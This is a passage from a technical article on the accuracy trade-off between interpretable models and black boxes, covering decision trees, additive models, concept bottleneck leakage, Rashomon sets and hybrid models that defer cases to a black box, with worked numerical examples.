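| Total with 50,000 cases | 4.2 | 1.6 |

The transparent model is more accurate with 500 cases but 2.6 points less accurate with 50,000. If a problem has many models that are almost equally good, one of them may be readable, and choosing it hardly raises the approximation error.

Noise can have the same effect as a small sample. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, trained decision trees on artificial data labelled by a tree of depth three. When they flipped a large share of the training labels at random, trees without a depth limit became less accurate on clean test data than depth-limited trees, because the larger trees had fitted some of the wrong labels.

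Smaller classes do not always have less estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if only the larger class contains an almost perfect model, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, which can cancel the smaller class's advantage. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also notes that networks with far more parameters than the classical theory seems to allow do not necessarily perform badly on new cases.

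### The exclusive-or problem

The simplest case of approximation error is the exclusive-or function, which has two features, each 0 or 1, and a positive label when exactly one of them is 1.

| | Second feature off | Second feature on |
|---|---|---|
| First feature off | Negative | Positive |
| First feature on | Positive | Negative |

A GAM gives each cell the score s(x₁, x₂) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Whatever the curves are, the two diagonals of the table have the same total:

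s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

Both sides equal 2β₀ + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). For the model to classify all four cells correctly, both scores on the right would have to be above zero and both scores on the left zero or less. The right side would then be greater than the left, which is impossible because they are equal. An additive model can therefore classify at most three cells correctly. The score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 gets three right and is wrong only when both features are on.

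If the four cells are equally common, an additive model can reach at most 75% accuracy, however much data it is trained on. Its AUC is always exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, because the two positive cells have the same average score as the two negative cells. Adding one pairwise term solves the problem, since the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 classifies all four cells correctly.

A decision tree of depth two also gets all four cells right, by checking the first feature and then the second. The difficulty is in training the tree, so its loss is optimisation error rather than the approximation error that limits the GAM. Most software grows trees greedily, choosing whichever split best separates the classes at that point and never revising it. Separation is commonly measured by the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of positive cases. Before the first split, half of the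 cases are positive and the impurity is 0.5. After a split on either feature, half of the cases in each branch are still positive, so the impurity is still 0.5 and the split appears useless. An algorithm that stops when no split helps will return a single leaf. One that continues has no basis for choosing the two relevant features, and may well choose an irrelevant third one that separates the sample slightly better by chance.

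### Interactions in real data

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared additive models with and without pairwise terms on six tabular datasets. The table shows the results for bike sharing, where the task is to predict rental counts, and for the three classification datasets. The GAM and GA2M are both EBMs. The last column gives the better result of two black boxes, XGBoost and a neural network.

| Dataset and measure | Linear | GAM | GA2M | Better black box |
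|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, root mean squared error | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Titanic survival, AUC | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| High income, AUC | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

On the bike data, replacing straight lines with curves lowers the error by 42, and adding pairwise surfaces lowers it by another 50. Koike attributes the second drop to strong interactions. For example, 8 a.m. is likely to be busy on a working day and quiet on a Sunday, and a model cannot express that by adding a curve for the hour to a curve for the type of day.

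Bike sharing is a regression task, however, and the classification datasets show little difference. Curves add 0.021 to the AUC for income, but pairwise terms add at most 0.008 on any of the three datasets. That 0.008 gain is on the Titanic data, which cover only 712 passengers and on which the AUC varied by about 0.04 between parts of the data. The diabetes data have more than 70,000 cases, so a shortage of data cannot explain why the black boxes did no better than a linear model there. The linear model's approximation error is probably small, and most of the remaining error is noise that no model could remove. Koike ran the standard models with default or fixed settings, so tuned black boxes might do somewhat better.

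Koike's own proposal, the bivariate additive model, restricts the GA2M further. An EBM's surfaces can have irregular contours, and with the default settings an EBM for the 13 features of the bike data may have 13 curves and 65 surfaces. A bivariate additive model has only surfaces, and each is a single smooth hill or valley:

f(x₁, x₂) = a × exp(−(u² + v²) / 2)

The number a sets the height. The software calculates u and v by measuring how far a case is from the centre of the hill along two perpendicular axes, which may be tilted, and dividing each distance by a width. The width can differ on the two sides of the centre. Training determines which pair of features each surface uses.

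The three-surface Titanic model has a hill that raises the score of women in first class, a valley that lowers the score of adults in third class, and a smaller hill for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the constant and the three surfaces add up to a score of −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92, which gives a survival probability of about 13%.

With 15 surfaces, the bivariate additive model had an error of 66.0 on the bike data. This was much lower than the error of the GAM, which has no interactions, and clearly higher than that of the EBM with pairwise terms. Adding surfaces generally improved accuracy, so a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. Koike did not test whether the hills are easier for readers to understand than an EBM's surfaces.

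### Limits on size and thresholds

A large enough tree can represent any interaction, so readable trees lose accuracy mainly because their size is limited. In van der Linden and colleagues' experiments on large real datasets, greedy trees with no size limit kept getting more accurate as the researchers added data, and grew to tens of thousands of nodes. Greedy trees limited to depth three stopped improving because the extra data no longer changed the algorithm's choice of splits.

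Thresholds can also make small trees less accurate. Suppose borrowers default when their debt exceeds half their income. The boundary between the classes is then a diagonal line, but each split in an ordinary tree compares a single feature with a fixed number. The tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and each extra step needs another split. On artificial data with this kind of boundary, greedy trees with no size limit were more accurate than the best small trees, but much larger. A logistic regression would represent the same boundary exactly with two weights and a constant, but it would fail on exclusive-or, which a small tree handles easily. Much of a transparent model's loss of accuracy may therefore come from a poor match between the model type and the data.

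Some training methods also restrict where the thresholds can be. To keep the search manageable, van der Linden and colleagues allowed thresholds only at ten quantiles of each numeric feature. If the true threshold for income lies halfway between two permitted values a tenth of the population apart, the nearest permitted one puts about 5% of applicants on the wrong side. In practice the restriction seems to matter less than this example suggests, because the researchers reached similar conclusions about how the training methods compare when they tried other ways of choosing the thresholds and a method that needs none.

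### When does an accurate small tree exist?

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked when a shallow tree can approximate a target, which could be a neural network or any other rule that assigns each case to one of two classes. They fix a family of simple questions with finite VC dimension, such as all comparisons of one feature with a threshold, and consider trees that use only those questions. The data may follow any probability distribution. They prove that exactly one of these statements is true for each target and family of questions:

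1. The target is not approximable. For some distribution, there is an error rate that no tree can get below, however large it is.
2. The target is approximable but not interpretable. For every distribution and every permitted error there is a tree that is accurate enough, but no limit on depth that depends only on the permitted error works for all distributions. This remains true even if the limit has to hold only once the permitted error is small enough.
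3. The target is uniformly interpretable at constant depth. There is a number κ such that, for every distribution and every permitted error above zero, some tree of depth κ or less is accurate enough.

Their example is a classifier that labels points inside a circle as positive. A tree that may use only vertical lines cannot separate two points that lie one above the other, so it cannot approximate the circle. A tree that may use lines in any direction can trace the circle as closely as necessary, but it needs more lines the closer the data lie to the edge. If no data fall within a narrow ring just outside the circle, a polygon whose edges lie within that ring separates the classes perfectly, so a fixed number of lines is enough for every such distribution.

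Surprisingly, the theorem shows that when the family has finite VC dimension, there are no targets for which the necessary depth grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. The proof uses boosting. If trees of some fixed depth can do slightly better than guessing on every distribution, a majority vote over a fixed number of them is accurate enough, and a single deeper tree can compute that vote. For families with infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows at most with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. They do not know whether a constant depth would be enough there too.

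A constant depth need not be a small one. Any target that depends on 30 yes-or-no features is uniformly interpretable, because a tree that checks all 30 is always right, but such a tree can have about a billion leaves. The logarithmic bound can be just as impractical. If trees of depth d always have an error of at most 1/2 − γ, the bound on the depth for a permitted error of ε is

d / (2γ²) × ln(1 / (2ε))

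For trees of depth two that are right 60% of the time (γ = 0.1) and a permitted error of 1%, this comes to about 391 questions. A different distribution or permitted error may also require a different tree. The theorem covers only approximation error, and Bressan and colleagues leave open how much data or computation finding the tree would take.

### Finding the best small tree

Computation is a serious obstacle in theory. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that a version of the search for an optimal tree is NP-hard, which means that a method that is fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many other problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that even if a tree with s leaves labels the data perfectly, finding an accurate tree with at most 2s leaves, or 100s, is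 still NP-hard when the permitted error is small enough. This holds even if the algorithm can look up the correct label of any input it chooses, as it could when copying a trained black box. According to *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024), even finding a small tree that is mildly correlated with the labels is intractable.

These results concern the worst case, and real data are often easier. Van der Linden and colleagues' program found optimal trees of depth four within seconds for 100,000 cases with 50 yes-or-no features, but needed over two hours for a million cases with 200 features. The program let them measure how much accuracy greedy training loses, by comparing greedy and optimal trees with the same depth limit on 109 real two-class datasets.

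| Depth limit | Average advantage of the optimal tree |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points of accuracy |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 |

Greedy trees with no depth limit were marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but five times larger. A developer who trains small trees greedily therefore loses one or two points of accuracy that optimal trees of the same size would keep. The researchers chose datasets with at most 50 features, eight of them numeric, so that the search for optimal trees would finish, and the advantage of optimal trees may differ on larger problems.

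More data does not necessarily help the greedy method. On artificial data generated by trees of depth three, greedy trees with a depth limit levelled off at 98% accuracy after about 1,000 cases, although a perfect tree of the same depth existed. Without the limit, they reached 100% but used 11 leaves where eight were enough.

Greedy training also has to optimise a substitute for accuracy. Suppose 30 of 100 borrowers defaulted, and a question divides them into two groups of 50 with 20 and 10 defaults. The best prediction in both groups is still repayment, so the number of mistakes stays at 30 and the question appears worthless when judged by accuracy. The Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.42 to 0.40, which is why greedy programs use it. A program that searches over whole trees can maximise accuracy directly, and van der Linden and colleagues found that this produced better trees than searching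 for the lowest impurity.

However, on small samples, optimal trees whose size had not been tuned were less accurate on new cases than greedy trees with the same depth limit. The greedy tree's optimisation error, in the formula at the start of this section, was therefore negative. This gap in accuracy disappeared once the researchers tuned the size by cross-validation.

Sometimes a larger class of models is easier to search than a smaller one. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "late payments and low income, or no job and high debt, or age under 21". No fast method can always find such a rule unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions. But every rule of this kind can be rewritten as a list of requirements, each of the form "A or B or C", which a simple algorithm can learn quickly.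 With 20 yes-or-no features there are 40 possible conditions and 40³ = 64,000 possible requirements, so the list may be far too long to read. Learning it also takes more data, because the necessary sample grows with the cube of the number of features instead of in proportion to it. The developer gets a less readable model with the same predictions because the readable one takes too long to find. The longer training times that Billa and colleagues report for sparse models are a milder case of the same problem.

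### Pixels and words

The discussion so far assumes that the features are meaningful. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that the columns of a table have no natural order, so a model loses little by treating each one separately. In images and text, however, neighbouring pixels or words form patterns, and a tree that checks one feature at a time has difficulty capturing them.

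For example, a black-and-white image has an edge between two neighbouring pixels when exactly one of them is on. This is the exclusive-or function, so a GAM on raw pixels cannot detect even a single edge. A GA2M could, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million pairs of pixels, and a shape such as a beak involves many edges at once. Shifting the photo slightly to one side would also change which pixels matter. A neural network learns intermediate features that handle these patterns, but people usually cannot interpret those features.

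### What concept bottlenecks lose and how it leaks back

A concept bottleneck model replaces unreadable features with named ones and discards everything else in the image. If two bird species have the same crown, wings and beak according to the list of concepts, the final step receives identical inputs for both and cannot distinguish them, even if the photos clearly differ.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by comparing six concept bottleneck models with an ordinary network, all using the same backbone. Three were "hard" models, which pass each concept to the final step only as present or absent. The other three were "soft" and passed on richer values, such as 0.93 for "striped wing".

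| Share of images classified correctly | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, and many classes share the same parts. The models recognised the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy, so faulty recognition does not explain the hard models' failure. A classifier that received the correct concepts still got only about 12% of the images right. If all classes were equally common, a system that could only sort the 158 classes into 19 groups and guess within each group would be as accurate. Even on Pascal-Part, which has four concepts for every class, the hard models lost 19 points or more. Alshami and colleagues report that hard models are difficult to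 train, so part of that loss may be optimisation error.

The soft models' results on PartImageNet are so far above the 12% that most of their accuracy must come from information that the concepts, as named, do not contain. Researchers call this leakage. With joint training, for example, the network may learn to give "wheel" a score of 0.93 for buses and 0.97 for lorries. Both scores appear to mean that a wheel is almost certainly present, but the final step can use the difference to identify the vehicle.

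One measure of leakage compares the predicted score ĉ with the true concept c:

max(0, I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, and I is how much knowing the score or the concept reduces it. If knowing whether a wheel is present removes 10% of the uncertainty and knowing the predicted score removes 15%, the leakage is 0.05. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models and more in soft ones, especially on the two datasets of objects and parts. The measure is calculated for one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread across several scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) therefore adds a score for leakage between concepts. It also presents pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage, so leakage cannot be detected from accuracy alone.

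Leakage undermines the explanation because, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out, a user can no longer read a score as the probability that the concept is present. It also makes corrections unreliable. A user who sees a wheel and raises its score from 0.93 to 1 to confirm it also erases the signal that the vehicle is a bus, which may make the prediction worse.

Hard models avoid most of this leakage, but their concept predictions may still be unreliable. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on synthetic images in which one of the bird's attributes had been swapped for another. Both hard and soft models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is below chance. The models seem to have memorised which concepts go with which species instead of detecting each concept in the image.

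A developer can check a concept bottleneck model for severe leakage by training a classifier on the true concept labels alone, as Alshami and colleagues did for PartImageNet. If the model is much more accurate than that classifier, its stated concepts cannot account for its predictions.

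## Can the accuracy gap be avoided?

A model type that cannot represent a pattern in the given features will miss it however much data the developer collects, but the developer can change the features. Rudin builds on this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of late payments. She argues that after such data is preprocessed, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between simple models, such as logistic regression or rule lists, and boosted trees or neural networks.

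One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately. The long form is also error-prone. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73). A benchmark that uses carefully checked data would not show any accuracy that courts lose to these errors.

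### Better data through readable models

Rudin also argues, more broadly, that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out most of a real project. Analysts normally train a model, look at what it learned, correct the data and start again. She took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using free-text trouble tickets, manhole inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made significantly larger gains by interpreting the models and reprocessing the data, because they found errors and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. In the end, the most accurate predictors were sparse models with features the team had constructed along the way.

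This shows that readability can raise the accuracy of a whole project, but it doesn't necessarily remove the gap, because a developer can also train a black box on the improved data once analysts have corrected a record or built a better feature. In New York the sparse models still performed better. However, that is only one project, described by a participant, and no second team tried to improve the same data using only black boxes.

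*Interpretable Machine Learning* extends the claim, stating that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off when one considers the full process. It does concede that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially in extremely small models. Its own recipe for training a transparent model has this trade-off built in:

minimise (average loss + C × interpretability penalty)

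The penalty could be the number of leaves in a decision tree. On fixed training data, raising the penalty's weight, C, never lowers the loss of the best solution and usually increases it, though accuracy on new cases may still improve.

### When the test rewards a dangerous pattern

The measured gap may also be wrong. For example, Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively.

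Suppose 5% of patients with asthma died under that treatment, and 20% would have died without it. A model that predicts 5% is perfectly calibrated for these patients on held-out data, because the same doctors treated the test patients. If someone notices the asthma term in the model and changes the prediction to 20%, the new prediction will count as a fourfold overestimate on the test data. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs the 20% figure, because it has to know what would happen to patients it sends home.

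A black box trained on the same records could learn the same pattern and keep its full test score. Part of its apparent advantage over the corrected model would then come from a dangerous prediction. How often this happens is unknown. After reading the model, someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise that the term is wrong for the intended use, and they cannot determine the right value from the held-out data.

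### The Rashomon set

Rudin and her colleagues also have a mathematical argument for expecting accurate simple models to exist. It starts from the Rashomon effect, the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. For a class of models F and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

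R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + θ}

Here L is the loss on the training data, such as the error rate, and f_best is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that makes at most 110 mistakes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, asked when the set must contain a simple model. They first treat the simple models as a random sample from the larger class. If a share r of the larger class is good enough, the chance that at least one of m simple models is good enough is about

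1 − (1 − r)^m

If r = 1%, a random sample of 459 simple models has a 99% chance of including an accurate one. The researchers acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. An additive model, for example, fails on the exclusive-or problem no matter how many curves one tries.

A second theorem drops the random sample and instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that similar models have similar losses. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set is guaranteed to contain a larger number of simple models. But the first condition already assumes much of what a developer wants to find out, which is whether simple models can imitate the good complex ones. Also, "simple" in these theorems refers to the size or complexity of a class of models, and the models in a small class may still be hard to read.

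The team then tested the idea on 38 classification datasets with five algorithms, including logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with θ at 5%. Whenever the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed similarly and did about as well on new cases as in training. The algorithms sometimes also performed similarly when the ratio was small.

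A "large" ratio in this study was around 10^−37 percent. At that ratio, the random-sample argument would require roughly 5 × 10^39 simple models, so it cannot explain why logistic regression did well. "Similar" meant within about five percentage points, which would hide many of the gaps that matter to a bank. The study does suggest a quick check, which is to run several standard algorithms of different complexity. If they perform about equally well, a search for an accurate transparent model is more likely to succeed.

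### How noise enlarges the set

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points to randomness in the labels as a reason so many models are almost equally good. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on events that no dataset records, such as a job offer.

A short calculation shows one way this can work. Suppose chance flips each label with probability ρ, regardless of the features. A model with error rate e on the original labels then has an expected error rate of

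e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

The difference in error rate between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 11.5%, flipping 20% of the labels raises their error rates to 26% and 26.9%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the second model moves into the Rashomon set.

The practical effect depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcomes themselves are random, the better model really has lost some of its advantage. But if clerks recorded the wrong outcomes, that model is still 1.5 points better at predicting the true outcomes, and the noisy test understates its advantage.

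Semenova and colleagues describe a longer process in which noise leads to simple models by influencing the choices of the person training them. The support differs from step to step.

| Step | Mathematical result | Experimental result |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise increases the variance of a model's loss | Theorems for several kinds of noise | – |
| Higher variance makes models do worse on new cases than in training | A theorem raises the upper limit on this difference, which may not change the difference itself | The difference grew with noise for decision trees on four datasets |
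| Analysts respond by choosing simpler models | None | Cross-validation chose shallower trees as noise increased |
| Simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios | A theorem for complete decision trees, with assumptions about the features and leaves | The ratio fell as trees or linear models became more complex, on 19 datasets |
| A large ratio means that an even simpler accurate model may exist | The 2019 theorems, with the conditions described above | The 2019 comparison of five algorithms |

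The model with 10% errors illustrates the first step. If each mistake counts as 1, the variance of its loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After the 20% flips, the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.19. All else being equal, this raises the main variance term in the upper limit by nearly half.

The researchers also measured the effect of noise directly. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels, repeated each noise level 25 times, and used a program that lists every sparse tree in the Rashomon set. On average, the number of trees in the set increased with noise. The share of cases on which these trees disagreed also increased, except on two datasets that were probably already noisy.

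Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and these measures rests mostly on experiments. A more important limitation for the accuracy gap is that this experiment compared trees of depth four or less with the best tree of that kind, rather than with the best black box. Finding more trees within a point of the best small tree does not show that any small tree is within a point of a neural network. The paper still concludes that it is a false premise that black boxes are likely to be more accurate on noisy human data. Its results make that conclusion more plausible but don't establish it.

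### Breiman's case for accuracy

Breiman (2001) named the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling*, but he drew a very different lesson from it. He criticised statisticians who assume a simple model of how the data arose, fit it, and then read its weights as facts about the world. He estimated that 98% of statisticians worked this way, while the other 2% treated the mechanism as unknown and judged models by how well they predicted new cases.

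Breiman argued that if a model represents nature poorly, the conclusions people draw from it may be wrong, however clear they are. The usual checks offer little protection against this. In a simulation with seven features, standard tests failed to reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Several models may also pass the checks while implying that different features matter. He therefore preferred to judge models by their accuracy on a test set, and argued that complex models could provide more reliable information about the data than simple ones. He expected simplicity and accuracy to conflict.

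In one consulting project, Breiman had to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, with 25,000 compounds for training and 5,000 for testing. Standard linear and quadratic methods were difficult to adapt to the data. A decision tree that could draw on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, designed with knowledge of chemistry, reached 95% accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. Breiman counted decision trees among the new algorithmic methods, although most researchers now consider small ones transparent. His divide between two cultures therefore doesn't match the divide between transparent models and black boxes.

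In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts Breiman's claim that many models are equally good but disputes his claim that accurate models generally have to be complex, arguing that computers have become much more powerful in the past 25 years. Better computers do help find small optimal trees, but they have also improved black boxes, as the rise of tabular foundation models shows.

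The two uses of the Rashomon effect are compatible. A lender can pick a readable model from the set and truthfully tell applicants how it calculated their scores. But a scientist who wants to know what causes default cannot treat that model's rule as the answer, because thousands of other models may fit equally well, and some may give a feature the opposite weight.

Breiman's case for accuracy is strongest for images, sound and text. *Interpretable Machine Learning* agrees that neural networks have an advantage on such data, and the only alternative it offers is partly transparent networks.

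### Can there be no strict trade-off and still be a gap?

Published results seem to conflict. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König et al., 2020) lists several studies in which simple models performed about as well as complex ones. For example, logistic regression matched random forests, boosting and neural networks in predicting abnormal fetal growth, and simple classifiers were competitive in credit scoring. Based on the TabArena leaderboard, however, tuned boosted trees should beat a tuned EBM on about two thirds of classification datasets, and the newest foundation models should beat it on nearly all.

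These findings are compatible, because a few ties are enough to refute a strict trade-off, but an average gap can remain. Suppose a black box beats a transparent model by an AUC of 0.004 on 65 of 100 datasets and loses by 0.002 on the other 35. There is no strict trade-off, because the transparent model wins on some datasets, but its average AUC is still 0.0019 lower.

Some of the disagreement arises because people have different transparent models in mind or rely on different evidence. A linear model can lose far more accuracy than an EBM. One review that Molnar and colleagues cite found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. This could justify choosing the simple model, but a hospital might refuse to accept the loss.

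Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with a simple model, adding complexity gradually, and choosing a black box only if the gain is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Whether a gain of 0.002 matters depends on how many decisions the model makes and how serious each mistake is, and no leaderboard measures either. Following this recommendation avoids unnecessary black boxes, but it doesn't close the accuracy gap where the gain is real and large enough to matter.

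### Several curves per feature

Another response is to design transparent models that capture interactions without the surfaces of a GA2M. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes one such type, the conditionally additive local model, which gives a feature several curves and uses simple conditions to choose among them:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ^(rᵢ)(xᵢ)

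For feature i, rᵢ is the index of the curve that applies, which depends on the other features. A lender's model might have one income curve for applicants with at most two late payments and another for everyone else. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour's curve for working days adds 246 rentals at 8 a.m., while its curve for days off subtracts 122.

To find the conditions, the training method looks for interactions in a black box, then grows a small decision tree for each feature that interacts strongly with others. By default, these trees have a depth of at most two, so each feature has at most four curves. The method keeps a tree only if it noticeably improves an additive model that imitates the black box. It then fits the curves to the original data.

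The researchers tested the method on 10 classification and 14 regression datasets. The table shows the share of cases classified correctly for six of the classification datasets. The GAM and GA2M are both EBMs.

| Dataset | GAM | Locally additive | GA2M | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving | 88.7% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Speech sounds | 82.7% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| Telescope signals | 85.8% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
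| Bank telemarketing | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| Home-equity credit | 72.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Recidivism | 68.3% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 66.4% |

XGBoost had no clear accuracy advantage over the GAM on half of the classification datasets. On the other half, the locally additive model closed a median of 31% of the gap. It almost eliminated the gap when predicting which customers would leave, where a few interactions evidently matter a lot. It was never clearly less accurate than the GAM, but the GA2M was clearly more accurate on three of the ten datasets and never clearly less accurate. In regression, the locally additive model closed a median of 37% of the gap where there was one. The researchers used fixed settings for every model, so a tuned XGBoost might be further ahead.

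This model adds about eight curves to a GAM, whereas the GA2M adds about 15 surfaces. The extra curves create jumps that a reader can overlook. If the lender's income curve switches at the third late payment, that payment changes the score twice, once through the late-payment curve and once by selecting a different income curve. The software marks these points with a dotted line and an arrow, but the size of the jump depends on the applicant's income.

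Deeper trees make the model more accurate but harder to read. On the classification datasets with an accuracy gap, the median share of the gap that the model closed rose from 17% at depth one to 41% at depth three. Over all ten datasets, the median number of feature pairs involved in the conditions rose from 2.5 to 10.8. The researchers say that a reader can compare two curves at a glance but not eight. The tree structure also varies with the training sample. When they trained the model five times on overlapping parts of each dataset, all five versions had the same full set of conditions for 71% of features. For the rest, the account of the interactions would depend on which cases the developer had left out.

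The team also tested how well people could read the models. Twenty-five participants answered questions about how the hour affects bicycle rentals, using either the conditional curves or the GA2M's curve and heatmaps. They were right 54% of the time with the conditional curves and 34% with the GA2M. Even the 13 participants with advanced knowledge of machine learning did much better with the conditional curves (65% versus 31%). The researchers did not balance the order of the two displays, so practice may explain part of the difference. They also did not test an ordinary GAM, so the study does not show how much the additional curves reduce understanding.

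## How do hybrid models divide cases between a transparent model and a black box?

A transparent model that is less accurate than a black box overall may still be just as accurate on most cases. A hybrid model therefore uses the transparent model for the cases it can handle about as well as the black box, and the black box for the rest. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, compares this to a hospital, where a resident or nurse can diagnose patients with textbook symptoms, while experienced doctors see the irregular cases.

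Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) use a black box to refine a transparent model's predictions by adding the effect of feature interactions. A reader can therefore follow part of every prediction, whereas with a hybrid model a reader can follow the whole decision in some cases and none of it in others.

### The prediction rule and its two objectives

The transparent part, f, gives each case x one of three outputs: positive, negative or "defer". If b is the black box, the hybrid predicts

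- f(x), if f(x) is positive or negative
- b(x), if f(x) is "defer"

Coverage is the share of cases that the transparent part decides itself. If the black box is more accurate, deferring more cases usually lowers the error rate, but it also lowers coverage. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, describe two ways to handle this trade-off. Let R be the hybrid's error rate and U the share of cases it defers, so that coverage is 1 − U. A developer can set a limit, t, on deferral:

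minimise R, subject to U ≤ t

or charge a penalty, λ, for each deferred case:

minimise R + λU

With λ = 0.1, deferring 100 cases is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten mistakes.

The rule for deferring to the black box must be readable too. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than two late payments, but a neural network chooses which applicants this rule applies to. Someone with three late payments could not tell whether the rule or the black box would decide their application. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, therefore want explanations to be sufficient, which Schwartz and colleagues define to mean that everyone with the same explanation gets the same prediction. To be sufficient, an explanation must also determine whether the system defers.

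Researchers have long studied classifiers that can decline to classify a case or pass it to a human expert. The mathematics is similar to that of hybrid models, but these classifiers are meant to reduce mistakes on uncertain cases, so their rule for deferring can be as complicated as the developer likes.

### A tree with four leaves

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants and a decision tree with four leaves. With λ = 0.1, the tree should defer a leaf's applicants to the black box if the black box's mistakes on them, plus 0.1 per applicant, total less than the tree's own mistakes on them.

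| Leaf | Applicants | Tree's mistakes | Black box's mistakes | Black box's mistakes plus penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 16 | 56 | Tree |
| B | 300 | 30 | 24 | 54 | Tree |
| C | 200 | 60 | 20 | 40 | Black box |
| D | 100 | 40 | 15 | 25 | Black box |

The tree alone makes 150 mistakes, an error rate of 15%, and the black box alone makes 75, or 7.5%. The hybrid makes 20 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 85 mistakes, or 8.5%, with a coverage of 70%. It achieves most of the black box's gain in accuracy while deferring only 30% of the applicants.

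Changing λ produces other hybrids. The tree defers a leaf to the black box when doing so prevents more than λ mistakes per applicant. Deferring prevents 4/400 = 0.01 mistakes per applicant for leaf A, 0.02 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.25 for D.

| λ | Deferred leaves | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.25 | None | 100% | 15.0% |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | D | 90% | 12.5% |
| 0.02 to 0.20 | C and D | 70% | 8.5% |
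| 0.01 to 0.02 | B, C and D | 40% | 7.9% |
| Below 0.01 | All | 0% | 7.5% |

This table omits the hybrid that defers only leaf C. If the lender lets the black box decide at most 20% of applications, that hybrid has the lowest error, 11%. No penalty λ produces it, because any λ low enough to defer C also defers D. Under the same limit, a lender who relied on the penalty would have to defer only D, for an error of 12.5%.

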